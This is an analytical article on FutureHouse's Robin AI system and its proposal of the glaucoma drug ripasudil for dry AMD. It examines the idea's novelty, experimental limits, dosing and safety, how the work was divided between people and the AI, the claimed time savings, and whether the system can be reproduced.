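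The test also used bacterial particles, whereas an RPE cell in the eye swallows outer segments, which are stacks of fatty membranes, and has to digest a fresh load of them every day for a lifetime. A three-hour test doesn't show whether the cell could keep up. If a drug speeds up swallowing but not digestion, undigested waste might build up inside the cell, which would be bad for an eye that already has too much of it. Tan and colleagues also describe how cells such as those of the RPE have to balance digesting what they swallow against autophagy, so more of one could mean less of the other.

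The ARPE-19 cells used in the experiments descend from the eyes of a 19-year-old donor and have been multiplying in laboratories for decades. The preprint shows that ROCK inhibitors can raise phagocytosis above its normal level in these healthy cells. But dry AMD is a disease of old age, and the hope is that a drug will restore phagocytosis in cells where it has declined. Old or diseased cells might respond more, because they have more to regain, or less, because something else in them is broken.

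These weaknesses are normal for a first screen. ARPE-19 cells are cheap and easy to grow, and with ready-made particles a small team can test many drugs in about a week. The usual next step is to repeat the best results in cells that are more like those in the human eye.

FutureHouse and Edison both report that the *Nature* version includes "validation in primary human retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) stem cells". Primary cells come from a donor's tissue and have spent far less time in culture than a cell line, so they usually keep more of their original characteristics. An effect that appears in both primary cells and the ARPE-19 cell line is less likely to be peculiar to ARPE-19.

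How much this adds depends on details that neither announcement gives, including which of the drugs the team tested in the primary cells, at what dose, and how large the effect was. The number of donors also matters, because RPE cells from different people can vary a good deal in how much they swallow, and a result from one donor might not hold for the next. The donors' health matters too, since tests on primary cells from a healthy eye wouldn't show how diseased cells respond.

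The list of authors gives some reason to think the later work was more demanding. *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, has four authors who were not on the preprint. One is Silvia Finnemann, who had co-written two of the papers on RPE phagocytosis that the preprint cites, including one on measuring the uptake of outer segments in cultured cells. Her laboratory would know how to run the test that Robin originally proposed, but it is unclear from either announcement whether the team ran it.

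## Was the ripasudil idea new, and how close is it to a treatment?

The idea was new in a narrow sense, and it is still a long way from being a treatment. In the preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD and for other retinal diseases in which abnormal blood vessels grow. They cite a 2016 review by Halasz and Townes-Anderson, *ROCK inhibitors in ocular disease*. They claim that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. In the abstract, they add that nobody had proposed ripasudil itself for dry AMD.

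According to Tran, the FutureHouse team also made a broader claim that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed any ROCK inhibitor for dry AMD, and said it would have been very hard to arrive at the idea without AI agents. The narrow claim fits the earlier research fairly well, but the broad one is doubtful.

### What researchers already knew about ROCK and the RPE

Mao and Finnemann came close to Robin's idea four years earlier, in *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021). They studied rats without MerTK, the receptor that triggers RPE cells to swallow photoreceptor tips. In these rats, the cells can bind the tips but can't swallow them, and the photoreceptors die.

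Mao and Finnemann fed the cells pieces of photoreceptor from pigs' eyes. Without a drug, a cup of actin formed beneath 9 per cent of the pieces stuck to the cells. With Y-27632, cups formed beneath 80 per cent, and the cells swallowed 2.6 times as much. The drug had a larger effect, about sixfold, on normal cells deprived of the protein that activates MerTK.

The experiments also suggested why the drug works. RhoA is the protein that switches ROCK on. In healthy rats, its activity was 28 per cent lower half an hour after the lights came on, when RPE cells do most of their swallowing, than an hour before they came on. In rats without MerTK, it stayed constant. MerTK therefore seems to start the swallowing by turning ROCK down, and a ROCK inhibitor can do the same when the receptor is missing. Mao and Finnemann suggested ROCK inhibitors, possibly as eye drops, for people who lose their sight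 because of faulty MerTK.

The step from there to Robin's proposal was to notice that phagocytosis is also weak in AMD, and this had already been published. Inana, Murat and colleagues (2018), in *RPE phagocytic function declines in age-related macular degeneration*, compared RPE cells from four donors with AMD and three without, and found much weaker phagocytosis in the AMD cells. They called this the first definitive evidence of the defect in human AMD. The donors with AMD were older on average (81 versus 70), so age may explain part of the difference. They also reported that cells derived from umbilical tissue restored phagocytosis, so the general aim of increasing it in AMD wasn't new either.

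Even the method had a precedent in another part of the eye. *Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor Treatment Promotes Proliferation and Phagocytosis* (2020) reports a flow cytometry experiment in which Y-27632 increased the uptake of fluorescent beads by cells from the eye's drainage tissue, which matters in glaucoma.

### Had anyone linked ROCK inhibitors to dry AMD?

Several groups had linked ROCK inhibitors to AMD for reasons other than phagocytosis. Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues (2017), in *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases*, reviewed the case for using them in AMD, based on immune cells, abnormal vessels and scarring, and applied it mainly to the wet form. Kamao, Miki and Kiryu (2019), in *ROCK Inhibitor-Induced Promotion of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cell Motility during Wound Healing*, found that Y-27632 made RPE cells move faster to close a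 gap, and hoped it would help AMD patients whose RPE had torn.

*ROCK Inhibition Promotes Attachment, Proliferation, and Wound Closure* (2016) is more relevant to dry AMD. It describes how blocking ROCK helps RPE cells grown from human embryonic stem cells, and a project to implant such cells in people with advanced dry AMD partly funded the work. But here the drug would aid a cell transplant rather than be a treatment in itself.

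The biggest problem for FutureHouse's broad claim is a paper that appeared six months before the preprint. In *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024) treated ARPE-19 cells, the line FutureHouse later used, with Y-39983, a ROCK inhibitor that is a stronger relative of Y-27632. After 48 hours the cells had 56 per cent more of the compartments used in autophagy, and several autophagy genes were more active.

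Catral and colleagues named ROCK as a potential target in AMD and suggested, based on their result, that ROCK inhibitors already approved for glaucoma could increase autophagy in the RPE. Ripasudil is one of the few such drugs. They wrote about AMD in general, but their argument is about drusen and undigested waste, and they treated wet AMD as a possible side effect. They had essentially proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form.

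The preprint doesn't cite this work. The earlier work also makes one of the preprint's findings less surprising, because Finch's analysis of the RNA sequencing data pointed to changes in autophagy genes too. The remaining claim to novelty is the link through phagocytosis and the choice of ripasudil specifically.

Ghareeb told Tran that wet and dry AMD share early changes in the RPE but have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they progress. These differences are a fair reason not to count a proposal for wet AMD as one for dry AMD, but they don't rebut Catral and colleagues.

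### The paper behind Robin's suggestion

Robin's choice of Y-27632 was based on a single paper on human donor cells. Ghareeb and colleagues cite that paper as Si, Zheng and Zhao (2023), *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, but this reference is a review of phagocytosis and autophagy in AMD and discusses neither ROCK nor Y-27632.

This looks like a mix-up in the reference list, but it means readers can't check how much of the idea was already in Robin's source. Robin had very little to add if that source mentioned AMD as a reason for the experiment, but if it was about basic cell biology, Robin made the connection to the disease.

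That Finnemann joined the authors of the *Nature* version suggests that at least one specialist found the idea worth pursuing.

### A new fact, a new combination or a new use?

People who disagree about whether Robin discovered anything often have different kinds of novelty in mind. The table separates them.

| Kind of novelty | In the dry AMD project | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Ripasudil increases phagocytosis in ARPE-19 cells, and Y-27632 raises ABCA1 activity | Mao and Finnemann showed that other ROCK inhibitors increase uptake in rat RPE cells |
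| A new combination of known facts | ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis, phagocytosis is weak in AMD, so these drugs might treat dry AMD | Catral and colleagues linked the same class of drugs to AMD through autophagy |
| A new use of a known drug | Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry AMD | Catral and colleagues referred to approved glaucoma drugs without singling out ripasudil |

The new facts came from the laboratory, as they do in any experiment. What Robin itself produced was the combination and the new use.

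Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine made a similar point in a *Nature* commentary on Robin and Google's Co-Scientist. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento wrote that the confirmed hypotheses in both papers mostly recombine published facts, and that it is still unclear whether such systems can go further.

Drug repurposing often works this way, as with dabrafenib for hearing loss, and FutureHouse built Robin to do it. Elemento's observation is therefore a good reason not to call ripasudil a breakthrough in biology, but it isn't much of an objection to Robin as a tool, because a drug could improve patients' sight even if the idea for using it was a recombination.

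A more damaging criticism is that the combination was obvious. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran that anyone in the field would have known this was a meaningful hypothesis. Andrew White of FutureHouse replied that it was great to hear people call the idea obvious in retrospect, because it meant they believed it. FutureHouse concedes that ripasudil is not a "move 37", a reference to a move by the AI program AlphaGo that astonished expert Go players in 2016.

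It is hard to judge afterwards how obvious an idea was. Four years passed between Mao and Finnemann's paper and the preprint, which is some evidence that specialists had missed the connection. But they may have thought of it and doubted that it would work, and Mao and Finnemann's own results gave them a reason for doubt. One way to test how obvious the idea was would be to ask several eye researchers who haven't heard of Robin to name ten drugs that might increase RPE phagocytosis, and see how many include a ROCK inhibitor.

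### What Robin proposed for ten other diseases

The preprint also lists Robin's candidates for ten other diseases, which give a broader picture of how original its proposals are, although nobody tested these candidates for the paper. Some of the drugs near the top were already approved for the disease in question. Ripasudil itself, which Robin proposed for glaucoma, had been approved for that use in Japan since 2014 (Okumura, Nakao and colleagues, 2017, *Rho Kinase in Eye Disease*).

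Resmetirom, an approved drug, is at the top of Robin's list for fatty liver disease. All ten drugs on the list had already been in clinical trials in people with the disease, so a specialist would have learned only how Robin ranked them.

The list for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, contains both good and bad choices. Pamrevlumab, ranked first, failed in a large late-stage trial in 2023. Claude was supposed to mark drugs down for known failures, so either the report on pamrevlumab left out the trial or Claude gave it too little weight. BI 1015550, now called nerandomilast, ranked third, and the FDA approved it for the disease in October 2025. It was a good pick but not a daring one, since the drug was already in late-stage trials when Robin proposed it.

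For chronic kidney disease, Robin's suggestions were much less conventional. All ten act on the inflammasome, a protein complex that sets off inflammation, or on steps close to it, and several are laboratory compounds. Robin had presumably chosen a test of inflammasome activity, which would have ruled out the standard kidney drugs. How new a list looks seems to depend a lot on how many drugs companies have already tried for the disease and how narrow the test is. Dry AMD had few established drugs, none aimed at phagocytosis, so Robin had a better chance of proposing something new for it than for fatty liver disease.

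Robin also has favourites. Nine of the 100 entries on the ten lists are ROCK inhibitors: five for glaucoma, three for Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease (an inherited nerve disorder) and one for pulmonary fibrosis. Of the 21 compounds on the preprint's list of doses for dry AMD, seven also appear on at least one of the other lists:

- Y-27632
- ripasudil
- TUDCA
- rapamycin
- resveratrol
- rolipram
- 4-phenylbutyric acid.

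These compounds act on processes that many kinds of cell share, and researchers have tried them in many diseases, so a system that reads papers will keep finding some evidence for them. Robin's repeated proposals don't make them bad suggestions, but they do make a ROCK inhibitor on any one list a weaker sign of insight into that particular disease.

### Would a ROCK inhibitor help cells that have MerTK?

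Mao and Finnemann's striking results came from cells in which MerTK was missing or inactive. When normal cells had both MerTK and the protein that activates it, Y-27632 did not change the number of actin cups. Another group's paper, *A ROCK Inhibitor Promotes Graft Survival during Transplantation of iPS-Cell-Derived Retinal Cells* (2021), reports a phagocytosis test done as part of a safety check. The group gave outer segments to RPE cells grown from reprogrammed human cells, and after 24 hours found no significant difference between cells treated with Y-27632 and untreated ones.

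The simplest explanation is that healthy cells already reduce ROCK activity when they need to swallow, so a drug that does the same adds nothing. The 24-hour test is weaker evidence than it looks, because untreated cells might have caught up by then even if the drug had sped up the treated ones. Both results still raise doubts about Robin's proposal, because people with dry AMD generally have working MerTK.

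Y-27632 and ripasudil may have increased phagocytosis in FutureHouse's healthy ARPE-19 cells because the bacterial particles in that test didn't activate MerTK, so the cells had not turned ROCK down by themselves. The drugs would then have supplied a signal that photoreceptor outer segments normally provide. In that case, the cells in the dish resembled those of Mao and Finnemann's rats more than those of a person with dry AMD. Repeating the experiment with outer segments, with and without the protein that activates MerTK, would show whether this is right.

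ROCK inhibitors could still help if ageing or AMD makes RPE cells too tense to swallow outer segments properly. This idea has some support, since Piskova and colleagues (2026) report that RPE cells that pull harder on their surroundings swallow fewer outer segments, and ROCK is one of the enzymes that control this pull. But showing that ROCK is overactive in AMD would require measuring it in cells from patients.

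The location of the waste is another reason for doubt. In rats without MerTK, debris piles up between the photoreceptors and the RPE, as expected if the cells can't swallow it. In dry AMD, much of the waste is inside the RPE cells or beneath them, so it is already past the swallowing stage. This suggests digestion or disposal is at least part of the problem, although the donor cells that Inana and colleagues tested did swallow less.

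Si and colleagues argue that autophagy is a better target than phagocytosis. They point out that the photoreceptor tips are full of fats that oxidise easily, and that processing them is a major source of the reactive molecules that damage RPE cells. A drug that only made the cells swallow more of the tips might therefore add to the damage.

The results from Catral and colleagues are encouraging because they suggest that a ROCK inhibitor could also increase autophagy. Even if Robin's reason for choosing ripasudil was wrong, the drug might then work in patients through the mechanism that Catral and colleagues had already proposed.

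### Can eye drops deliver enough of the drug?

Some ripasudil does reach the back of the eye. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave rabbits radioactively labelled eye drops and found the drug in the retina and in the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind it. *Translational Research in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2021) reports that ripasudil drops reduced abnormal vessel growth in an animal model of that disease, so enough of the drug reached the back of the eye to have an effect.

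The dose in Robin's test, 100 µM, was very high, however. The Japanese eye drops contain 0.4 per cent ripasudil, or about 12,000 µM, and a drop has a volume of roughly 0.04 ml. The gel that fills the human eye has a volume of about 4 ml. If a whole drop got inside and spread evenly through the gel, the concentration would be

12,000 µM × 0.04 ml / 4 ml = 120 µM

So the entire drop would have to enter the eye to produce about the concentration used in the dish, but tears wash most of it away and only a small fraction gets in. Ordinary drops almost certainly can't keep the human retina at 100 µM for four hours.

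A much lower dose of ripasudil may be enough. Mao and Finnemann used 25 µM of Y-27632, and 5 µM of H-1152, a close chemical relative of ripasudil, also worked. Testing lower doses would be cheap and would show early on whether eye drops are worth pursuing.

If drops are too weak, doctors could inject the drug. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that ripasudil injected into cats' eyes increased blood flow in the retina. But patients can already get injections of one of the approved complement drugs, so injected ripasudil would lose much of its appeal.

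### Is it safe for years of use?

Ripasudil's safety record in glaucoma is an advantage over a new compound. According to *Rho-Kinase Inhibitors for the Treatment of Refractory Diabetic Macular Oedema* (2021), the main side effect of ROCK inhibitors in the eye is redness. But ripasudil's record comes from drops at the usual dose, which act mostly at the front of the eye, so it is limited evidence of what would happen if the retina received far more of the drug for years.

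Abnormal blood vessels are the most obvious worry. In Catral and colleagues' experiment, the ROCK inhibitor reduced thrombospondin-1, a protein that restrains vessel growth, by 28 per cent. They warned that this could in theory increase the risk of wet AMD. In most of the animal studies that Yamaguchi and colleagues review, ROCK inhibitors reduced abnormal vessels, but in one of them H-1152 increased vessel growth. A trial in dry AMD would have to monitor patients closely for this, as the complement drugs already carry a similar risk.

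ROCK also has other functions in the RPE. Catral and colleagues found that their cells changed shape within 48 hours but survived. In healthy rats, the ROCK pathway becomes less active around the time the RPE cells do their swallowing and then recovers, so a drug that blocked it all day might interfere with what it does at other times. Ripasudil blocks both forms of the enzyme, ROCK1 and ROCK2. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite a study of age-related immune changes in AMD in which a drug that blocks only ROCK2 helped, but fasudil, which blocks both, did not.

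### What a trial would need

FutureHouse described Robin as a way to "pre-clinically validate" treatments. But preclinical testing normally includes animals, and the preprint reports only experiments on cells. The *Nature* version includes tests on primary human cells, which are not animal tests either.

Animal tests will be less informative than usual. Mice and rats have no macula and don't naturally develop dry AMD, so researchers have to imitate parts of the disease, for example by damaging the RPE. Giving ripasudil drops to Mao and Finnemann's rats would be a good test of whether the drug can restore phagocytosis in a living eye, but success would be better evidence that it could help people with faulty MerTK than that it could treat dry AMD.

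In people, the drug could only help where RPE cells are still alive, so doctors would have to treat patients before geographic atrophy sets in or try to slow its spread at the edges. Atrophy develops and spreads slowly, so a trial would need many patients and probably at least a year of treatment. Ripasudil's existing safety data might shorten the earliest stage of testing, but not this trial.

Ripasudil would also have to compete for money and patients. Retina Today's *Dry AMD Pipeline 2026* lists at least 16 experimental treatments that act on the complement system alone. Companies own these candidates and can hope to profit from them for many years. Ripasudil has been on sale since 2014, so a company has less reason to pay for a large trial of it.

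## How much of the work did people do, and how much time was saved?

When Rodriques and colleagues announced Robin in 2025, they wrote that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". They also said that Robin had generated the "experiment choices" autonomously. But the preprint by Ghareeb and colleagues describes many choices that people made, some of which probably affected the results. The table is based on the preprint's account of the dry AMD project.

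| Step | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a disease | Nothing | Chose dry AMD |
| Choose a test | Proposed ten, ranked them and picked phagocytosis | Wrote the prompts |
| Choose drugs | Proposed 30 and ranked them | Wrote the prompts and supplied the preferences behind the judge's criteria |
| Decide what to test | Provided the ranked list | Took the top five, and later ten from a second set |
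| Design the experiment | Wrote an outline | Chose the cell line, replaced photoreceptor fragments with bacterial particles, set doses from the literature |
| Run the experiment | Nothing | Everything |
| Prepare the data | Nothing | Matched wells to drugs, sorted the RNA readings and aligned them to the human genome |
| Analyse the data | Wrote and ran the code, set the gates, did the statistics | Wrote Finch's prompts and repeated the analysis independently |
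| Choose the next step | Suggested RNA sequencing and a second set of drugs | Agreed and ran the experiments |
| Present the results | Drew the data figures for the main text | Reformatted the plots and wrote the paper |
| Stop | Nothing | Decided when a candidate was good enough |

Robin set the project's direction by choosing to increase phagocytosis and to try a ROCK inhibitor. A biologist who had contributed both ideas would expect to be an author of the paper. FutureHouse's claim is therefore roughly right about the hypotheses, although people wrote the prompts.

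It is wrong about the experiments, because people set the doses and switched to bacterial particles. Both decisions make the results harder to interpret. *Put the Lab in the Loop* also understates the human input by limiting it to naming diseases and running the experiments the AI proposed.

According to the preprint's abstract, Robin produced all the "experimental plans". In the *Nature* abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, this became "experimental directions". The later wording is more accurate, because Robin suggested which experiments to do but people planned how to do them.

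Accounts differ on how much human judgement went into picking the drugs. According to *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, the testing relied on experts to judge which of Robin's hypotheses were most feasible. The preprint states only that the team took the top five drugs from Robin's ranking, which needs hardly any judgement. If experts did remove impractical drugs first, they deserve more of the credit for Y-27632's success.

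### Why an outline isn't a protocol

Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin writes experimental outlines but doesn't yet produce "precise, executable protocols". AACR reports the same limitation for the *Nature* version of the paper.

For the phagocytosis test, the outline amounted to giving RPE cells a drug, feeding them fluorescent photoreceptor fragments and measuring the uptake by flow cytometry. Someone then had to settle dozens of details. For example, the team:

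- left the cells for a week without changing the liquid they grew in
- prepared each drug at twice the intended concentration, because adding it to an equal volume of liquid would halve it
- shook the particles with ultrasound for ten minutes, presumably to break up clumps
- suspended the cells in a solution without calcium or magnesium, which help cells stick together.

A mistake in any of these could spoil the result without causing an obvious failure. If the particles had clumped, for instance, a few cells might have swallowed whole clumps and raised their well's average. A technician with only Robin's outline would have to know about such problems already or discover them by trial and error.

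Some of this knowledge is hard to get from papers, which usually describe the procedure that worked but not the failed attempts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls this tacit knowledge, such as the know-how needed to get a cell line to grow. One remedy it discusses is to give agents "skills", which are often simple text files with instructions for a particular task. A laboratory could write down its phagocytosis procedure once, and an agent could then adapt it for each new set of drugs.

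Robin also lacked information about the laboratory. The team used the bacterial particles because they were available, and a company donated one of the drugs, rapamycin. Robin could not have learned what the laboratory had in stock by reading, but someone could have given it a list.

People set the doses by looking them up in the literature, which is the kind of job that Crow does. Robin could probably have drafted the list, although a person would still have needed to check it.

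### The critics and FutureHouse's reply

In a commentary that Stuff republished from The Conversation, RMIT University's computing dean argues that Robin and Google's Co-Scientist both rely heavily on people to define the scientific question, check whether the predictions make sense and decide which to pursue. The dean adds that the scientists overrode several of Robin's suggestions for the experiments. The preprint contains only one clear case, the switch to bacterial particles, so the others may come from the *Nature* version.

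In the commentary, the dean also argues more broadly that AI scientists will need models that connect text to structured data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, because language is often vague and science has to be specific. The headline of a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *New 'AI scientists' are improving*, describes this as a matter of "fundamental limits". Robin's outlines are a fair example of the vagueness. But most of what people had to add to them was practical detail, which they could have given Robin in words and which better models of proteins wouldn't have supplied.

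The need to check Finch's data analysis is a stronger reason for keeping people involved. In the tests reported with the *Nature* paper, Finch scored 47.9 per cent on biostatistics tasks and only 15.3 per cent on bioinformatics tasks, according to *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, an article from the technology policy think tank ITIF. In the preprint, the human analysis was the only sign that Finch's 7.5-fold figure for ripasudil might be far too high.

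Konrad Kording, the neuroscientist who thought the ripasudil idea was obvious, also doubted the preprint's claim to have fully automated discovery. He told Tran that it may be too early for the "big dream" of taking people out of research, and stressed the need for human oversight. In the same article, Andrew White of FutureHouse credited Robin only with the computational work, which is a more modest claim than "entirely AI-driven". Nobody quoted in the article disputes White's description.

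The Robin paper's term, "semi-autonomous", fits the table well because people are in charge of the steps between ranking the drugs and analysing the data. Scripps AI Enablement similarly classifies Robin as a semi-autonomous system with checkpoints.

*Nature* published the paper on the same day as an editorial called "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". The newsletter *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026) quotes the editorial's final paragraph, which gives advice about funding and attitudes more than it assesses Robin. It encourages scientists to explore what AI co-scientists can do, but also to "rise above the din of AI hype" and speak up for their own importance, and it adds that not every grant proposal needs an AI project.

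A comment piece in the same issue, by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, raises a problem more directly relevant to Robin. According to the newsletter's summary, junior scientists learn to judge research partly by cleaning raw data and reading the literature, and if they hand these jobs to AI, they may never learn enough to supervise it. FutureHouse could check Finch's gates because it had someone who knew how to set them by hand. A laboratory that used Finch because nobody there could analyse flow cytometry data would be unable to make that check.

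According to Nature Asia, both FutureHouse and Google DeepMind emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. Yet Rodriques and colleagues say FutureHouse's mission is "to automate scientific discovery". Scientists are still in the loop with Robin, but it's hard to see how that could continue if the mission succeeded.

### An hour for every paper

The preprint doesn't estimate how much time Robin saves, but the *Nature* version does. ITIF reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours for people. That is about three seconds per paper for Robin and 59 minutes for a person. The number of papers matches the preprint's 151 for choosing a test plus about 400 for choosing drugs.

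An hour is a reasonable time for reading a research paper carefully, but few scientists would read all 551 that way. They would discard most of them after looking at the titles and abstracts, and read the rest. If a scientist spent two minutes on each abstract and an hour on each of the 40 most useful papers (both numbers are invented), the work would take about 18 + 40 = 58 hours, roughly a ninth of the estimate. An eye researcher would need even less time, having already read some of the papers.

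If Crow still selects passages as PaperQA2 did, Robin doesn't read every paper in full either, and the estimate compares a person's careful reading with Robin's selective reading.

A scientist skimming the literature could easily have dismissed the one paper that Robin's case for Y-27632 depended on. Someone from outside ophthalmology would also struggle to tell from an abstract which papers mattered. A person who wanted to cover the same ground as Robin might therefore need close to 540 hours, but most people would have spent less time finding a drug to test.

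### What do the other estimates count?

According to the *Nature* paper, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, people would need somewhere between 872 and 937 hours to do all the thinking in one cycle, while Robin needs under two. The human estimate is equivalent to about 22 or 23 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. AACR instead reports that the time needed to get ready for an experiment fell from more than 300 hours to less than two.

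| Reported by | Work counted | People | Robin | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Reading 551 papers | 540 hours | About 30 minutes | About 1,080-fold |
| Clinical Laboratory International | All the thinking in one cycle | 872 to 937 hours | Under 2 hours | More than 436-fold |
| AACR | Getting ready for an experiment | Over 300 hours | Under 2 hours | More than 150-fold |

The 540 hours of reading are probably part of the larger total, which would leave 332 to 397 hours for everything else. This range might be the source of AACR's figure, and dividing it by two hours gives a saving of up to about 200-fold. But it would be odd to leave out the reading when counting the time needed to prepare an experiment, and AACR doesn't explain what its figure includes.

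The range of 872 to 937 hours is less precise than it looks, because more than half the total depends on the assumption of an hour per paper. The total would fall to between 602 and 667 hours at 30 minutes per paper, and to between 467 and 532 at 15 minutes.

The remaining hours raise a similar problem. Robin wrote 40 long reports and made 345 comparisons between pairs of proposals. If the estimate includes time for a person to do all of this, it again measures how long it would take to imitate Robin. A small group of experts choosing between 30 drugs would more likely discuss the list in a meeting or two than write up 300 separate comparisons.

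The comparison also sets hours of human labour against what appears to be Robin's running time. Five people could share 900 hours of labour and finish in four and a half weeks, and Robin can send many requests to the language models at once. It is unclear whether Robin's figure includes the time people spend on tasks such as writing prompts and checking the output.

Checking Robin's work could easily take more than two hours. If a scientist spent an hour checking each of the top five drug reports and an eight-hour day repeating Finch's analysis, the total would rise from two hours to 15, and the saving would fall from 450-fold to 60-fold. That would still be a huge improvement, but checking would take up most of the time, so making Robin twice as fast would save only one hour in 15.

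All the figures for people working without Robin are estimates, since nobody has reported giving the same task to such a team. FutureHouse could ask several groups of scientists to find drugs that increase RPE phagocytosis without using Robin, record their hours and test their choices alongside Robin's. That would measure the time saved and show whether the people who took longer chose better drugs.

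### Why a project speeds up much less

Even if Robin does cut 900 hours of thinking to two, a project gets faster only to the extent that thinking was what held it up. If thinking takes T weeks, laboratory work takes L weeks, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, then

overall speed-up = (T + L) / (T/s + L)

However large s becomes, the result can't exceed 1 + T/L. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

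In an illustration with invented numbers, three scientists share 900 hours of thinking, which takes them seven and a half weeks, and then do the laboratory work. With Robin, the thinking takes so little time that the table counts it as zero.

| Laboratory work | Whole project without Robin | Whole project with Robin | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9.5 weeks | 2 weeks | 4.8-fold |
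| 6 weeks | 13.5 weeks | 6 weeks | 2.3-fold |
| 26 weeks | 33.5 weeks | 26 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| 52 weeks | 59.5 weeks | 52 weeks | 1.1-fold |

The first row is closest to a single round of Robin's drug tests. Just growing the cells took more than a week, even if every drug was already in stock. The last row is closer to a clinical trial, where saving a few weeks of reading would hardly matter. Robin's advantage is smaller still because people can read papers while the cells grow, which the table doesn't account for.

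FutureHouse's team took about 11 weeks from conceiving Robin to submitting the preprint. Two turns of the cycle, at under two hours each, would take less than four hours, or under 1 per cent of one person's working time over that period. The team spent nearly all the remaining time on work Robin didn't do, such as building the system, running experiments and writing.

The same schedule suggests that Robin did save time. If each turn had needed 900 hours of human thinking, four people would have had to work on it full-time for all 11 weeks. A small team that was also building software and growing cells could hardly have done that.

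Forecast time savings for drug development as a whole are much smaller than Robin's figures. ITIF cites a 2023 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Wellcome Trust, which projected that AI could cut the time and cost of discovery and preclinical work by 25 to 50 per cent. Even a 50 per cent cut in time would only double the speed. ITIF also cites a study in which 5 of 15 AI-assisted drugs that reached clinical trials did so in under four years, compared with a historical average of five to six. This is weak evidence of a saving, because it compares the fastest third of one group with the average of another.

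In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman accepts that Robin and Co-Scientist took hours to do reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. Even so, Blekhman predicts in the title that there will be no general speed-up for now.

Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents, similarly argues in an article that agents have made ideas easy to produce, but testing them remains slow and costly, and many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities to run their experiments. For laboratories short of facility time, producing ideas faster mostly adds to the number of experiments waiting to be run.

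Better ideas would help such a laboratory more than getting ideas faster. Suppose it can test ten drugs per round and normally has to try 40 before finding one that works. If Robin's ranking halved that number, the laboratory would need two rounds instead of four, saving weeks of bench work however long the ranking took. The size of this benefit is still unknown.

Automated laboratories could shorten the experiments themselves, but they are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow. Their results also need checking. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 *Nature* paper that reported making dozens of new materials in days at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

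## Can other laboratories use Robin, and how do other systems differ?

Other laboratories can use Robin's method, but they can't repeat the published run exactly. The code is open, but it relies on paid agents that run on Edison Scientific's computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have retired the language models that FutureHouse used with it. Similar systems are now available, including Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Edison's own Kosmos. Like Robin, most of these leave the laboratory work to people.

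### What is free and what isn't

FutureHouse released Robin's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Finch has the same licence, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, but Crow and Falcon are proprietary and free only for research. A drug company could therefore adapt Robin, but it would presumably have to pay for Crow and Falcon, the agents that read the papers, or replace them.

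Academics will probably have to pay too. By May 2026, Ghareeb and colleagues were telling all users to create a profile with Edison, buy credits and generate a key, which works like a password and lets a user's copy of Robin call Crow and Falcon over the internet. Under the first version of the instructions, FutureHouse supplied the key with a free allowance, although Ghareeb and colleagues warned that a run with the paper's settings would exceed it. At that time, users had to apply separately for Finch, which was in a closed trial. Robin's data analysis now runs through Edison's platform.

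The literature searches should still be cheap. At the prices Bragg and colleagues reported in 2025, ten Crow reports on laboratory tests and 30 Falcon reports on drugs would cost about $13. The smaller searches, the other language models and the data analysis would add to this, and Edison may charge more now. Even so, the total would probably be small compared with the cost of testing a few drugs in cells.

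A bigger drawback is that Edison Scientific hosts the agents, so users have no copy to fall back on when the company changes them, as it already has. The Monarch Initiative, a consortium that links data on genes and diseases, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that FutureHouse retired Falcon and that Edison's replacement does essentially the same job. Crow and Falcon now share the name "Literature". A close replacement is good enough for a laboratory that wants ideas for drugs, but not for one that wants to check the published results.

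Finch is different because its code is public. A hospital that can't send patients' data to an outside company could run Finch on its own computers, with a language model of its choice, and feed the findings back into Robin by hand. The hospital would need to do some programming, because Robin's notebook sends data to Edison by default.

An online catalogue of AI research projects rated Robin in May 2026, giving it three out of three for the transparency of its design but only one for reproducibility, because the full analysis needs Edison's paid service. The reproducibility score is slightly too high, because the catalogue lists the parts that propose tests and drugs as usable offline, when they call Crow and Falcon and so also need an Edison key.

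Someone who doesn't want to pay can still learn a lot from the example runs for ten other diseases. They include every literature review and report, the result of each comparison between two proposals, and the final strength of each drug. Outside researchers could, for instance, use them to check the citations in Falcon's reports, which would fill one of the main gaps in FutureHouse's own testing.

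### Can anyone repeat the dry AMD run?

Nearly all the models used in the dry AMD run have been retired. The table gives their retirement dates, taken from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The last two rows assume that Bragg and colleagues were right about which models Crow and Falcon used.

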